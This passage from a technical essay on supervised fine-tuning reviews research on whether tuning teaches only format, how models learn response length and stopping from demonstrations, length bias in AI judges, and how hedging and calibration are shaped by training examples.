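The method has several weaknesses. It labels only wrong answers, so a fall in reasoning errors partly reflects the same rise in accuracy already measured. Raghavendra and colleagues point to the close correlation between reasoning errors and total mistakes ($r^2$ of 0.98 for mathematics on Llama 3 8B), but format errors correlate at 0.93, and with four stages of training the difference means very little. The prompt about mathematical reasoning included the fact that the answer was incorrect, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to find a flaw. The factual test had only 100 questions.

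The timing is better evidence than the correlations. Accuracy kept rising after format errors levelled off, which should not have happened if format had been the only thing left to learn. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the mathematics models showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a separate benchmark used to check for this.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, concluded nearly the opposite, that format imitation explains most of what supervised fine-tuning adds to small models' performance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already strong in mathematics, on ten worked solutions, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 64.0. They then damaged the ten examples in different ways and trained again. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the original gain remained.

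| Content of the ten examples | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step-by-step solutions | 64.0 | 100% |
| Step-by-step solutions with incorrect answers | 62.6 | 94% |
| Steps in disrupted order | 52.4 | 56% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% |
| Steps with mismatched solutions | 46.7 | 34% |
| Final answers only | 8.3 | None; worse than no training |

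Ten examples are far too few to teach mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Wrong answers also did surprisingly little harm. The conclusion about format is harder to accept, because Yang and colleagues use "format" to mean the step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, not just layout such as headings and boxes. Someone who learns to work out the area of each room before adding them up has learned more than how to lay out an answer. Training on mismatched solutions, which still looked like worked mathematics, removed about two thirds of the gain, and on one of the five benchmarks the model ended up below its starting point.

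Yang and colleagues also found that increasing the number of examples per subject area from ten to 2,500 did not improve results further. The average over four benchmarks was 65.3 with ten and 64.2 with 2,500. They suggest that the model had already learned the format. But the examples came from the official fine-tuned version of the same model, which averaged 66.8 on those tests. A model trained to imitate another is unlikely to outperform it, so the plateau may reflect the limits of the official version rather than of learning from demonstrations.

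The result also depends heavily on the model. Ten examples closed 86 per cent of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its official fine-tuned version, but only 22 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and about 1 per cent for DeepSeek-Math 7B. Yang and colleagues conclude that weaker models can't generalise from so few examples. Training settings may partly explain the difference. DeepSeek-Math's scores on four of six benchmarks were identical before and after training, which suggests the training hardly changed it, and Marquardt and Brule saw much the same with small datasets and a low learning rate.

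This largely reconciles the two papers. Raghavendra and colleagues worked with general-purpose base models, which had more to learn about solving problems, while the Qwen model needed little more than a prompt to start working in steps. How much of a training set's effect is "format" seems to depend on the model as much as on the examples.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

Part of this disagreement is about words. One side takes "the model already has the capability" to mean that a few examples will bring out everything it can do, and the other takes it to mean that they will bring out a good deal. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the phrase with a quantity. Let $T$ be a task with a way of scoring answers, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

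$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model's weights, which don't count towards the length. Without the weights, a program that solves 90 per cent of school mathematics problems would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be enormous. On this definition, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many such tasks once the model is available.

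No procedure can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers built programs and measured their lengths. Some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, some contained a small set of additional weights, and others contained a prompt. The length of any working program is an upper limit on the complexity, because a shorter one might exist.

The examples were compressed using the model itself, so each token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. This is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss expressed in bits, so an opening the model would be very unlikely to choose takes many bits, whether or not it has anything to do with the task.

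The programs were very short. A 4,358-bit program raised the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. At least 2,832 of those bits were the Python script, which leaves under 200 bytes for the examples or prompt. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, raised the same model to 78.4 per cent. The researchers compare the size of this larger program to that of a single image from a standard photo collection.

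They use the target score to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program may reach 72 per cent while a much higher score needs a far longer one, so rising accuracy with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis as they define it. This is a good reply to a critic who expects a handful of examples to bring out a model's full potential. But it also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because they don't specify how short a program, or how high a score, would count as superficial. For the pretrained SmolLM3 3B, accuracy on GSM8K stopped improving only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, so whether its adaptation to mathematics counts as superficial depends on the target score one chooses.

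Format doesn't appear in the definition. A short program shows that the model needed little added information, but not what that information was about. The rule "Recommend the cheapest product that does the job" is under 60 characters long, yet an assistant that followed it would give different advice to nearly everyone choosing a washing machine, in the same layout as before. A newspaper's style guide can fill hundreds of pages without affecting what any article reports. And 151 kilobytes is small next to a model but has room for about 25,000 words of rules in uncompressed English.

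The same gap in the argument appears at a much smaller scale. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). One theory they offer is that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Twenty-six bytes are certainly too few to teach a model arithmetic, but the result would fit equally well with a tiny change in something other than style, such as one that made the model check its working.

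Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstration doesn't mark which of its features matter for the task, so the model has to store "both the useful structure and the irrelevant details". In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts. If they are right, a model picks up some information about format from demonstrations because they contain so much of it, even when the task requires none.

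### Three claims, with different evidence

People cite the superficial alignment hypothesis for at least three claims: that models learn format fast, that format is all they learn, and that a few examples suffice for any task.

**Models learn format fast.** This claim has the best support. The evidence includes the levelling-off at 100 examples and a case with only eight, which Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small base model, and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 35.0 per cent on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned it on eight three-line examples, each containing a nonsensical sum in the right layout, the same reinforcement learning brought it to 69.3 per cent. The examples contained no correct mathematics, so the gain must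 have come from the layout. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9 per cent. The claim holds only if the learning rate is high enough.

Misra and colleagues' other experiments are strong evidence that models learn more than format from fine-tuning examples. They took 6,913 worked solutions from GSM8K and inserted realistic errors, such as multiplying where the problem called for division, usually carrying each error through to the end. The layout stayed the same, so the errors wouldn't have mattered if the model had learned only layout. But accuracy after supervised fine-tuning fell from 43.6 per cent with correct examples to an average of 13.8 per cent when every example was faulty. The most damaging kind of example had correct working followed by a wrong final answer.

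Yang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers did almost no harm, but they used only ten examples and a model much better at mathematics. Ten examples may teach a model how to set out a solution without teaching it to get the answer wrong. If so, models pick up format before they pick up errors, which explains much of the apparent conflict, and studies that use only tiny datasets will tend to overstate how much format matters.

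A supporter could reply that pretraining text contains plenty of wrong sums, and that the faulty examples merely selected that part of it. That may be right, but if "format" includes whether an answer is correct, the claim no longer rules anything out.

Teaching a model new facts tests the pretraining premise more directly. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and fine-tuned the model on a question about each. It then answered 65 per cent of those questions correctly, up from 8 per cent. The test repeated the training questions, so this is mostly memorisation. And 100 facts are few enough to be consistent with a model learning "almost entirely" in pretraining.

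Their test that supplied the news item in the prompt is more informative. The model had to combine the item with a second fact, for instance to name the father of the year's most-streamed artist. The base model did this 34 per cent of the time, a model tuned on LIMA's examples 48 per cent, and a model trained on older two-step questions 71 per cent. Learning to answer like an assistant accounts for at most 14 points of the 37-point gap between the base model and the model trained on two-step questions. Practice at the task, or at least at its form of answer, seems to account for the rest.

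None of this proves that fine-tuning creates abilities from nothing. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes behaviours already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends its reach. On this view, supervised fine-tuning can do either, because good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour the model would not have produced on its own. Most of the gains described here could come from the first kind of training, but they would still be gains in what the model gets right, not just in how its answers look.

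Zhou and colleagues wrote only that a rather small set of examples could "sufficiently tune" a model, not that a few examples suffice for any task. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the stronger claim that a small set saturates performance on a given task. Some later work comes close to that claim. *LIMO* (2025) used 817 worked solutions, while a rival dataset has 114,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes the success of a similar set of 1,000 to reasoning ability the model already had from pretraining, and concludes that no amount of later training can bring out a capability that pretraining didn't provide. The explanation is plausible for those 1,000 examples, but they don't support the broader conclusion, because success with little data shows nothing about what much more data could do.

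Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, examined where small training sets stop working. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Training on 500 to 1,000 solutions raised accuracy on medium problems from about 10 to about 90 per cent, whichever branch of mathematics the solutions came from. The same number of unusually short solutions worked less well, so how a demonstration is written can affect whether a model gets the answer. However, Sun and colleagues had sorted the problems by difficulty partly by whether models trained on such small sets could solve them, which makes the success on medium problems less surprising.

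On hard problems, models trained on small sets of examples reached about 25 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples and flattened out near 65 per cent. The models often took the right approach but were unreliable over many steps. One model trained on about 1,000 examples solved the four stages of a geometry problem 100, 100, 87.5 and 37.5 per cent of the time when given each one separately. The product of these rates is 33 per cent, close to the 37.5 per cent it scored on the whole problem. A few examples can show a model how to approach such a problem, but reliability at every stage seems to take many more.

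Under the hypothesis, later training only draws out abilities a model already has. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) expects this to hold mainly for light training, the kind used to specialise a model. He thinks Zhou and colleagues were partly right, but for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its scores on chat-style evaluations, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to harder tasks. Developers of leading models now spend a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning, where the hypothesis has much less support. A developer who writes 200 demonstrations to teach an existing assistant one rule is doing light training, and can expect the assistant to pick up the format of the demonstrations early, probably before it has learned the rule reliably.

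## Response length learned from examples

A model also learns from its demonstrations when to stop. At each position, it assigns a probability to the end-of-turn marker, as it does to every other token, and the response ends when the sampling program draws that marker. Response length therefore depends on the same kind of prediction as word choice.

### Stopping as a learned prediction

Take a crude model that gives the end marker the same probability, $h$, at every position. The 200 invented pieces of advice contain 60,000 tokens, of which 200 are end markers and 59,800 are not. The part of the SFT loss that depends on $h$ is

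$$-\,200\log h \;-\; 59{,}800\log(1-h)$$

This is smallest when $h$ is 200/60,000, or 1 in 300. A model that stops with chance $h$ at each token writes $1/h$ tokens on average, so this one would write 300, the average length of its demonstrations.

| Chance of stopping at each token | Mean length, in tokens | Share of responses over 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67% (1 in 150) | 150 | 2% |
| 0.33% (1 in 300) | 300 | 13% |
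| 0.17% (1 in 600) | 600 | 37% |

The top and bottom rows differ by half a percentage point per token, and by a factor of four in length.

A real model hardly ever stops mid-sentence and is much more likely to stop where an answer could be complete. Suppose the advice about the student loan could end after the recommendation (80 tokens), the reasons (200 tokens), or the objection and closing hedge (300 tokens). If the untuned assistant stops at the first point half the time and, when it continues, stops at the second 60 per cent of the time, its mean length is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.2 × 300 = 160 tokens. All 200 demonstrations continue past the first two points. If training cuts the chance of stopping at each of them to 5 per cent, the mean rises to about 284 tokens.

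Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model no explicit signal to be brief, because the end marker appears once per response and counts no more than any other token. They are right about the weighting, but in a response of 300 tokens including the marker, the other 299 also train the model on when to end. Each is an example of continuing, so it lowers the marker's probability at that point.

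From the 200 examples, the model could learn to stop after roughly 300 tokens, after a closing hedge, or once it has covered what the user asked. All three rules fit the examples, but they would lead to different answers when someone asks what time zone Lisbon is in. The model can also learn to stop based on something irrelevant, such as the prompt layout that made answers from Tülu 3, an open model, 70 per cent shorter.

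The longest examples also limit how long a model's responses can be. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed demonstrations above a certain length from a set of 180,000 chat demonstrations and fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter base model GLM-4-9B on the rest. They then asked it for articles of up to 4,000 words.

| Longest response allowed in training | Share of the data kept | Longest output, in words |
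|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 |

The last two training sets differ by about 3,400 examples in 180,000, and that difference doubled the longest output. So few examples hardly change the average length, so the average can't explain the doubling. A more plausible explanation is that when no training response passes 1,000 words, every response that gets close to 1,000 ends soon afterwards, and the model learns a high chance of stopping there. Pretraining on much longer documents didn't prevent this. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words each, the models they trained produced outputs of more than 10,000 words.

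### Length and verbosity

A response is verbose if it contains words that add nothing the reader needs. Token count doesn't measure this, because a 2,000-word review of a lease may have no such words and a nine-word answer may have eight.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people rate about 21,000 responses on several qualities, including a scale that runs from succinct to verbose:

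| Score | The response, given what the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| 0 | As concise as it can be |
| 1 | Rather short, though it could lose a little more |
| 2 | Neither long nor short |
| 3 | On the long side, with room for more detail |
| 4 | Particularly lengthy, wordy or full of extra detail |

Under the guidelines, raters judge verbosity against what the user expects, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. In one example, a user pastes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" scores 0 for verbosity and the full 4 for helpfulness. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" scores 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness.

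This measures length relative to the request, which is better than a token count. But it doesn't measure padding, because the guidelines allow a score of 4 for either repetition or "rich and insightful detail". Finding padding requires something closer to the deletion test for telling content from style.

The ratings also give some idea of how much people value length. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, and between the number of characters and helpfulness 0.08, so neither accounts for even 1 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. In an earlier version of the dataset, with shorter responses from a weaker model, the figures were 0.26 and 0.20. The near-zero correlations in the later version count against the idea that people simply prefer more text. Length may still matter, because raters may mark down both responses that are too short and responses that are too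 long, and the two effects would cancel out.

### Training on the longest examples

Language models used as judges posed a problem in two 2024 studies. In one, *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 written by an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on these and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 1,030 new instructions with those of rival models. The fine-tuned model beat those trained on the full 52,000, on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest for quality, and on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. Against the LIMA model, it won 46 per cent of comparisons and lost 28 per cent. GPT-3.5 had given most of the long examples 3.5 out of 5, below the usual cut-off of 4.5 for selecting good data.

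Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much the same. A model tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples won 68 per cent of comparisons against one tuned on the whole set, and lost 20 per cent. For each of three datasets, a model tuned on the shortest examples lost at least 79 per cent of comparisons with one tuned on the full data. But on WizardLM, a dataset with more elaborate instructions, the model tuned on the longest 1,000 examples lost to the one tuned on all 70,000, and Shen needed the longest 4,200 to win.

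Training on long examples may have produced better answers, or the judges may have simply preferred longer ones. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by making the competing answers equally long. In one test they blocked the end marker for the first 150 tokens of each rival model's answer, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. That is weak evidence, because a model forced to continue past where it would have stopped mostly adds padding. Their other test, with models built on Mistral 7B, was fairer. They asked the rivals for a set number of paragraphs and the long-trained model for as few words as possible. The average lengths were 197 tokens against 184 in one pairing and 143 against 158 in the other, and the long-trained model won both times. LIMA provides a third comparison, since its training responses are more than twice as long as the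 Alpaca ones but the two models wrote answers of similar length.

Human evaluators also preferred the model trained on long examples, choosing it over the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71 per cent of 425 judgments. The researchers asked them to ignore length, but they may not have managed to. Shen read 50 of the comparisons in which GPT-4 had preferred the model trained on long examples. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4 chose that model's answer for its extra detail, which Shen agreed was helpful. In 4, GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. Shen also told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdicts, and 94 per cent of them stayed the same. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was unbiased, because a biased judge that couldn't follow the instruction would also have kept its verdicts.

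Tests with fixed correct answers don't need a judge. Across seven of them, Shen's model trained on long examples averaged 49.9 per cent, compared with 46.2 for the model trained on all of Alpaca and 47.4 for the untuned base model. On a similar set of tests, Zhao and colleagues found that training on the longest examples raised the base model's score of 53.1 per cent by about 1 point, while training on LIMA's examples raised it to 55.9. The longest examples therefore did worse than LIMA's on these factual tests, even though the judge had preferred them. The long examples did teach something useful, but the judges' verdicts probably exaggerate how much.

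It's also doubtful that length made the long examples useful. Shen found that four verbs ("write", "generate", "create" and "compose") account for 70 per cent of the instructions with the longest responses, so selecting for length also selected for a kind of task. Neither study trained on long and short answers to the same prompts. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 long responses with better structure and detail. Trained on the rewritten set, the same base model gave slightly shorter answers, averaging 1,732 characters instead of 1,810, and its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark nearly doubled, from 3.2 to 6.0 per cent.

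### Correcting a judge for length

Those two win rates are not corrected for answer length. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers with those of a strong model. Wang and colleagues explain that the benchmark's developers later added a correction because the judge tended to favour longer answers. The corrected figure, called the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long.

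The idea is to fit a formula to the judge's choices that has a separate term for length. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + b\,d)}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $b$ is how strongly the judge responds to it, and $q$ is everything else that makes the judge prefer one model. Setting $d$ to zero gives the corrected rate. Suppose a model's answers are usually the longer ones, and the fit gives $q = -0.2$ and $b\,d = 0.6$. Its ordinary win rate is about 60 per cent and its length-controlled rate about 45, so it was winning on length.

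This correction makes it harder to climb a leaderboard by writing more, but if the extra length held details that the user wanted, some of their value can be attributed to length instead. The estimate is also least reliable for a model that always writes far more than its rival, because there are few pairs of similar length to check it against. The correction changes only the score, so a model can have a good length-controlled win rate and still give users 400-word answers to yes-or-no questions.

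### Inherited reasoning length

Since 2025, much of the evidence about length has come from reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. Developers often fine-tune a small model on traces from a stronger one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to several small models trained this way, and found that they wrote longer responses than their base models or models trained by reinforcement learning. In many of the wrong answers, the model repeated itself in a loop. One model wrote "wait" 577 times and a single paragraph 180 times, and reached its length limit before it gave an answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, repetition accounted for over 60 per cent of wrong answers. Training on shorter traces from a Gemini model led to less repetition, though the two sets of traces came from different models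 as well as differing in length.

Wrong answers were longer than right ones on average. Length may not have caused the errors, because hard problems take more working and are easier to get wrong, and an answer stuck in a loop is both very long and wrong. The same gap appeared in a model trained by reinforcement learning.

The most direct evidence about stopping comes from a change that involved no training. At the end of each repeated block, the end marker was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 87.5 per cent of cases, but the model went on without choosing it. The researchers raised its score slightly while the model was writing:

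| Model | Mean tokens | Mean tokens, end marker favoured | Accuracy | Accuracy, end marker favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained on 1,000 traces | 4,843 | 1,984 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 1.5B, trained on DeepSeek's full set | 5,870 | 2,616 | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| 7B, trained on DeepSeek's full set | 4,078 | 2,547 | 88.2% | 89.0% |

Responses shrank by 38 to 59 per cent and accuracy held up, so a good part of the text was unnecessary. The loops most likely occur because good traces contain none, so no demonstration shows a model how to get out of one.

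Other models learned the length of their training traces without such severe failures. *$\pi^2$* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's reasoning had a distribution of output lengths very similar to the larger model's.

In *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026), Wu, Xiao and colleagues compared three teacher models. They gave each the same questions about long documents and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each teacher's reasoning and answers. They tested the teachers and the trained copies on CL-bench, whose tasks require a model to apply rules and facts from a document it has just read.

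| Teacher | Teacher's thinking, median tokens | Student's thinking, median tokens | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2,821 | 2,936 | 20.9% | 19.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3,764 | 4,109 | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 7,850 | 7,626 | 23.9% | 22.8% |
| None (student before training) | – | 3,026 | – | 13.7% |

Each student's thinking came within 10 per cent of its teacher's in length. The GLM row is weak evidence that students inherit length, because that student already thought for about that long before training, but the student of Qwen3.8-2.4T more than doubled the length of its thinking to match its teacher's. Students didn't inherit test scores in the same way. Kimi-K3 scored highest of the teachers, but its student scored lowest of the students, 7.3 points below Kimi-K3.

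Wu and colleagues suggest that the student copied Kimi-K3's brevity without the ability needed to get good results from short reasoning. In one task, the model plays a grumpy neighbour who is helping to install a doorbell and must gruffly rebuff personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether the neighbour has one at home. Kimi-K3 passed this task, but its student used 155 tokens of reasoning, told the user to look in the box for a spare, and missed the rule about personal questions. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T used 408 tokens, went through the rules one at a time and noticed that rule. This is a single case, but it illustrates the risk of copying a short trace from a strong model, which may leave out steps that a weaker model needs.

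The French company Mistral had the opposite problem with the assistant versions of its small Ministral 3 models. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes adding various proportions of long reasoning traces to the demonstrations. With more traces, the assistant scored higher in science and mathematics, but it also began to reflect excessively, talk to itself and backtrack, opening an answer with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem" and later interrupting itself with "Wait". The developers considered this unnatural in a general chat model. They don't report how often it happened, or whether it also happened with everyday requests.

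The separate reasoning version of the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, became verbose and sometimes never stopped after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training it to match a teacher model's full set of next-token probabilities made it less verbose. That may be because those probabilities include the teacher's chance of stopping at every position, while an ordinary demonstration shows only whether the writer stopped there.

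Reinforcement learning can shorten or lengthen responses, depending on the reward. With a mild penalty for length, Zhang, Huang and colleagues cut one model's average response from 5,770 tokens to 1,105 at almost the same accuracy. Wu and colleagues rewarded their best student model for each requirement an answer met, and the median length of its thinking rose from 7,626 tokens to 10,481. When they penalised length, its thinking fell to 4,012 tokens and its score dropped from 24.6 to 20.9 per cent, lower than before reinforcement learning.

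### Asking for a different length

An inherited length matters less if users can override it by asking, but some older evidence suggests that they couldn't always. No prompt that Zhao and colleagues tried changed the length of answers from their tuned Llama 2 7B models, though prompting did work on their Mistral models. The ceilings in the *LongWriter* experiment held even when the models were prompted for more than twice as many words. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models wrote substantially less than their vendors' claimed maximum when asked for that much.

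Fine-tuning can weaken the effect of a setting as well as that of a prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, has an adjustable setting for reasoning effort. After fine-tuning on the traces in *$\pi^2$*, its outputs grew most at the low setting, which users presumably choose to keep them short.

Recent models do better when asked for short answers, but they still often miss the exact word count. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models gave the exact number 49.5 per cent of the time and missed by 0.7 of a word on average. Asking them to "avoid using any number of words other than" the target cut the success rate to 28.9 per cent and raised the average miss to three words. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for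 Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) reports that, for OpenAI's o4-mini, requesting a word count close to the model's natural length often fails to control the length, and that asking for bullet points doesn't make an answer shorter.

Developers can also train for obedience to a requested length. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, rewarded a model according to how close it came to a requested number of words, $c$:

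$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number it wrote. A 150-word answer to a request for 100 earns 0.5. They also trained the model to count the words in its own responses, on the theory that models miss targets because they have no good internal sense of length. Across four small models, scores on three tests of length-following rose by about 21 points on average, and general ability fell by about 1.5.

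None of these experiments measures how a small, uniform set of demonstrations affects a model that already follows length requests well. After training on 200 pieces of advice of 300 tokens each, an assistant might write 300 tokens when the user doesn't specify a length but still give one sentence when asked for one, or it might drift towards 300 tokens whatever the user asks for. To find out which happens, a researcher could ask for one sentence, 50 words, 150 words and 600 words, before and after training, and compare how closely the actual lengths match the requested ones.

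## Hedging learned as a habit and as a report of uncertainty

The 200 invented pieces of advice are all the same length, and they all end with "Of course, this may not be right for everyone," including any that would suit nearly everyone. A model that copies the line wastes some tokens, but it does more harm to readers, who use hedges to decide which answers to check. Once a model adds hedges by habit, readers can't tell which ones it added because it was uncertain.

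### Three kinds of hedge

A hedge can express the model's own uncertainty, as in "I think the bridge opened in 1931, but I'm not sure." It can indicate that a question is unsettled, as in "Historians still disagree about why the Bronze Age palaces fell." It can also be just a verbal habit, as in "It could perhaps be argued that regular sleep may have some benefits."

The three hedges can be told apart by whether they would remain if the model had been trained on far more text. The first should disappear, because the model could then give the date the bridge opened. The second should stay, because more text wouldn't settle a question that historians haven't settled. The third would probably stay too, but for no good reason, since nobody seriously doubts that sleep is good for people.

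Counting hedging words doesn't show whether a model hedges out of habit or because it is uncertain. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated audit that prompts a model on contested topics and measures the share of answers with no hedging words. A share above 33 per cent is treated as a sign of overconfidence, so a model that hedged every answer would pass. The audit's test suite also covers settled topics. Comparing the two kinds of topic is more useful, because if a model hedges equally often on both, its hedging carries no information about whether a topic is settled.

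### Calibration and faithfulness

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the claims it makes with 70 per cent confidence are true. To measure calibration error, researchers usually group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, so a perfect score is 0.

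Fine-tuning can make calibration worse. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found a calibration error of 0.13 for a base model, Pythia 7B, and 0.36 for Dolly, a version of it fine-tuned on instructions. These figures concern the probabilities the models gave to answers, not the words they used. The base model had the lower error even though it was close to guessing, because it gave the options nearly equal probabilities and its low confidence was therefore justified.

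Faithfulness compares a model's words with its own confidence, whether or not the model is right. A model that gives the same wrong date for a battle every time, and states it flatly, is being faithful. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score a response containing the assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\,\right|$$

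Here $\mathrm{dec}$, the decisiveness, is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion based only on the response's wording. To find $\mathrm{conf}$, the confidence, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion. If 8 of the 20 contradict "The bridge opened in 1931", confidence is 0.6. If the model stated the date flatly, decisiveness is 1 and the score is 0.6. If it wrote "It probably opened in 1931" and readers take that to mean 70 per cent, decisiveness is 0.7 and the score is 0.9.

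To compare models, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bands of confidence, average $F$ within each band, and then average the bands. A model that states everything flatly gets 0.5, because its score on each answer equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands. Five GPT and Gemini models didn't hedge at all when simply asked factual questions, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped a little, but the best score was 0.70, and even then decisiveness was only weakly linked to confidence.

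The measure is flawed because it can reward hedging that is only a habit. If a model attached "maybe" to every answer, and readers always took that to mean 50 per cent, its words would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average across the bands, giving it a score of about 0.75. It could therefore outscore every model that Yona and colleagues tested, even though its hedges don't reflect its confidence. A score in this range means little unless the model's decisiveness also rises and falls with its confidence.

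### What a tuned model does when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how demonstrations affect answers at the edge of a model's knowledge. They call a question unfamiliar if it involves concepts beyond what the model learned in pretraining. For a familiar training question, the model already has some association between question and answer, and fine-tuning can build on it. For an unfamiliar one it has no such association, and learning each answer separately is hard. It can still reduce its loss by learning what kinds of response go with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

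$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that when users ask a fine-tuned model something unfamiliar, it falls back on a single distribution over responses that ignores the question. This is the distribution that, of all those that ignore the question, has the lowest loss on the unfamiliar training examples. Under the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, it gives each response the share it has among those examples. If 60 out of 100 have the response "I don't know", that response gets a probability of 0.6.

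They tested it on Llama 2 7B by changing only the responses to unfamiliar training questions. One experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with answers A to D. They rated a question as more unfamiliar the lower the probability the base model gave to the correct letter. In both training sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. Both tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards a 50% probability each for B and C.

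The other experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. This time the grade was the number of wrong answers among 12 samples from the base model.

| Responses in the training set | What the tuned model did as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Gave more and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Wrote "I don't know" more and more often |
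| As many "I don't know" responses as in the second set, but not matched to familiarity | Its mix of responses did not change with familiarity |

Every response in the first set was true, but the model still learned to make up answers to unfamiliar questions. The second and third sets contained the same amount of hedging, but only the second used it where the model lacked knowledge.

Longer answers showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on ordinary plot summaries for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show. It wrongly replied that Sam was a small yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. The model gave about as much detail on obscure titles as on famous ones, but more of it was false.

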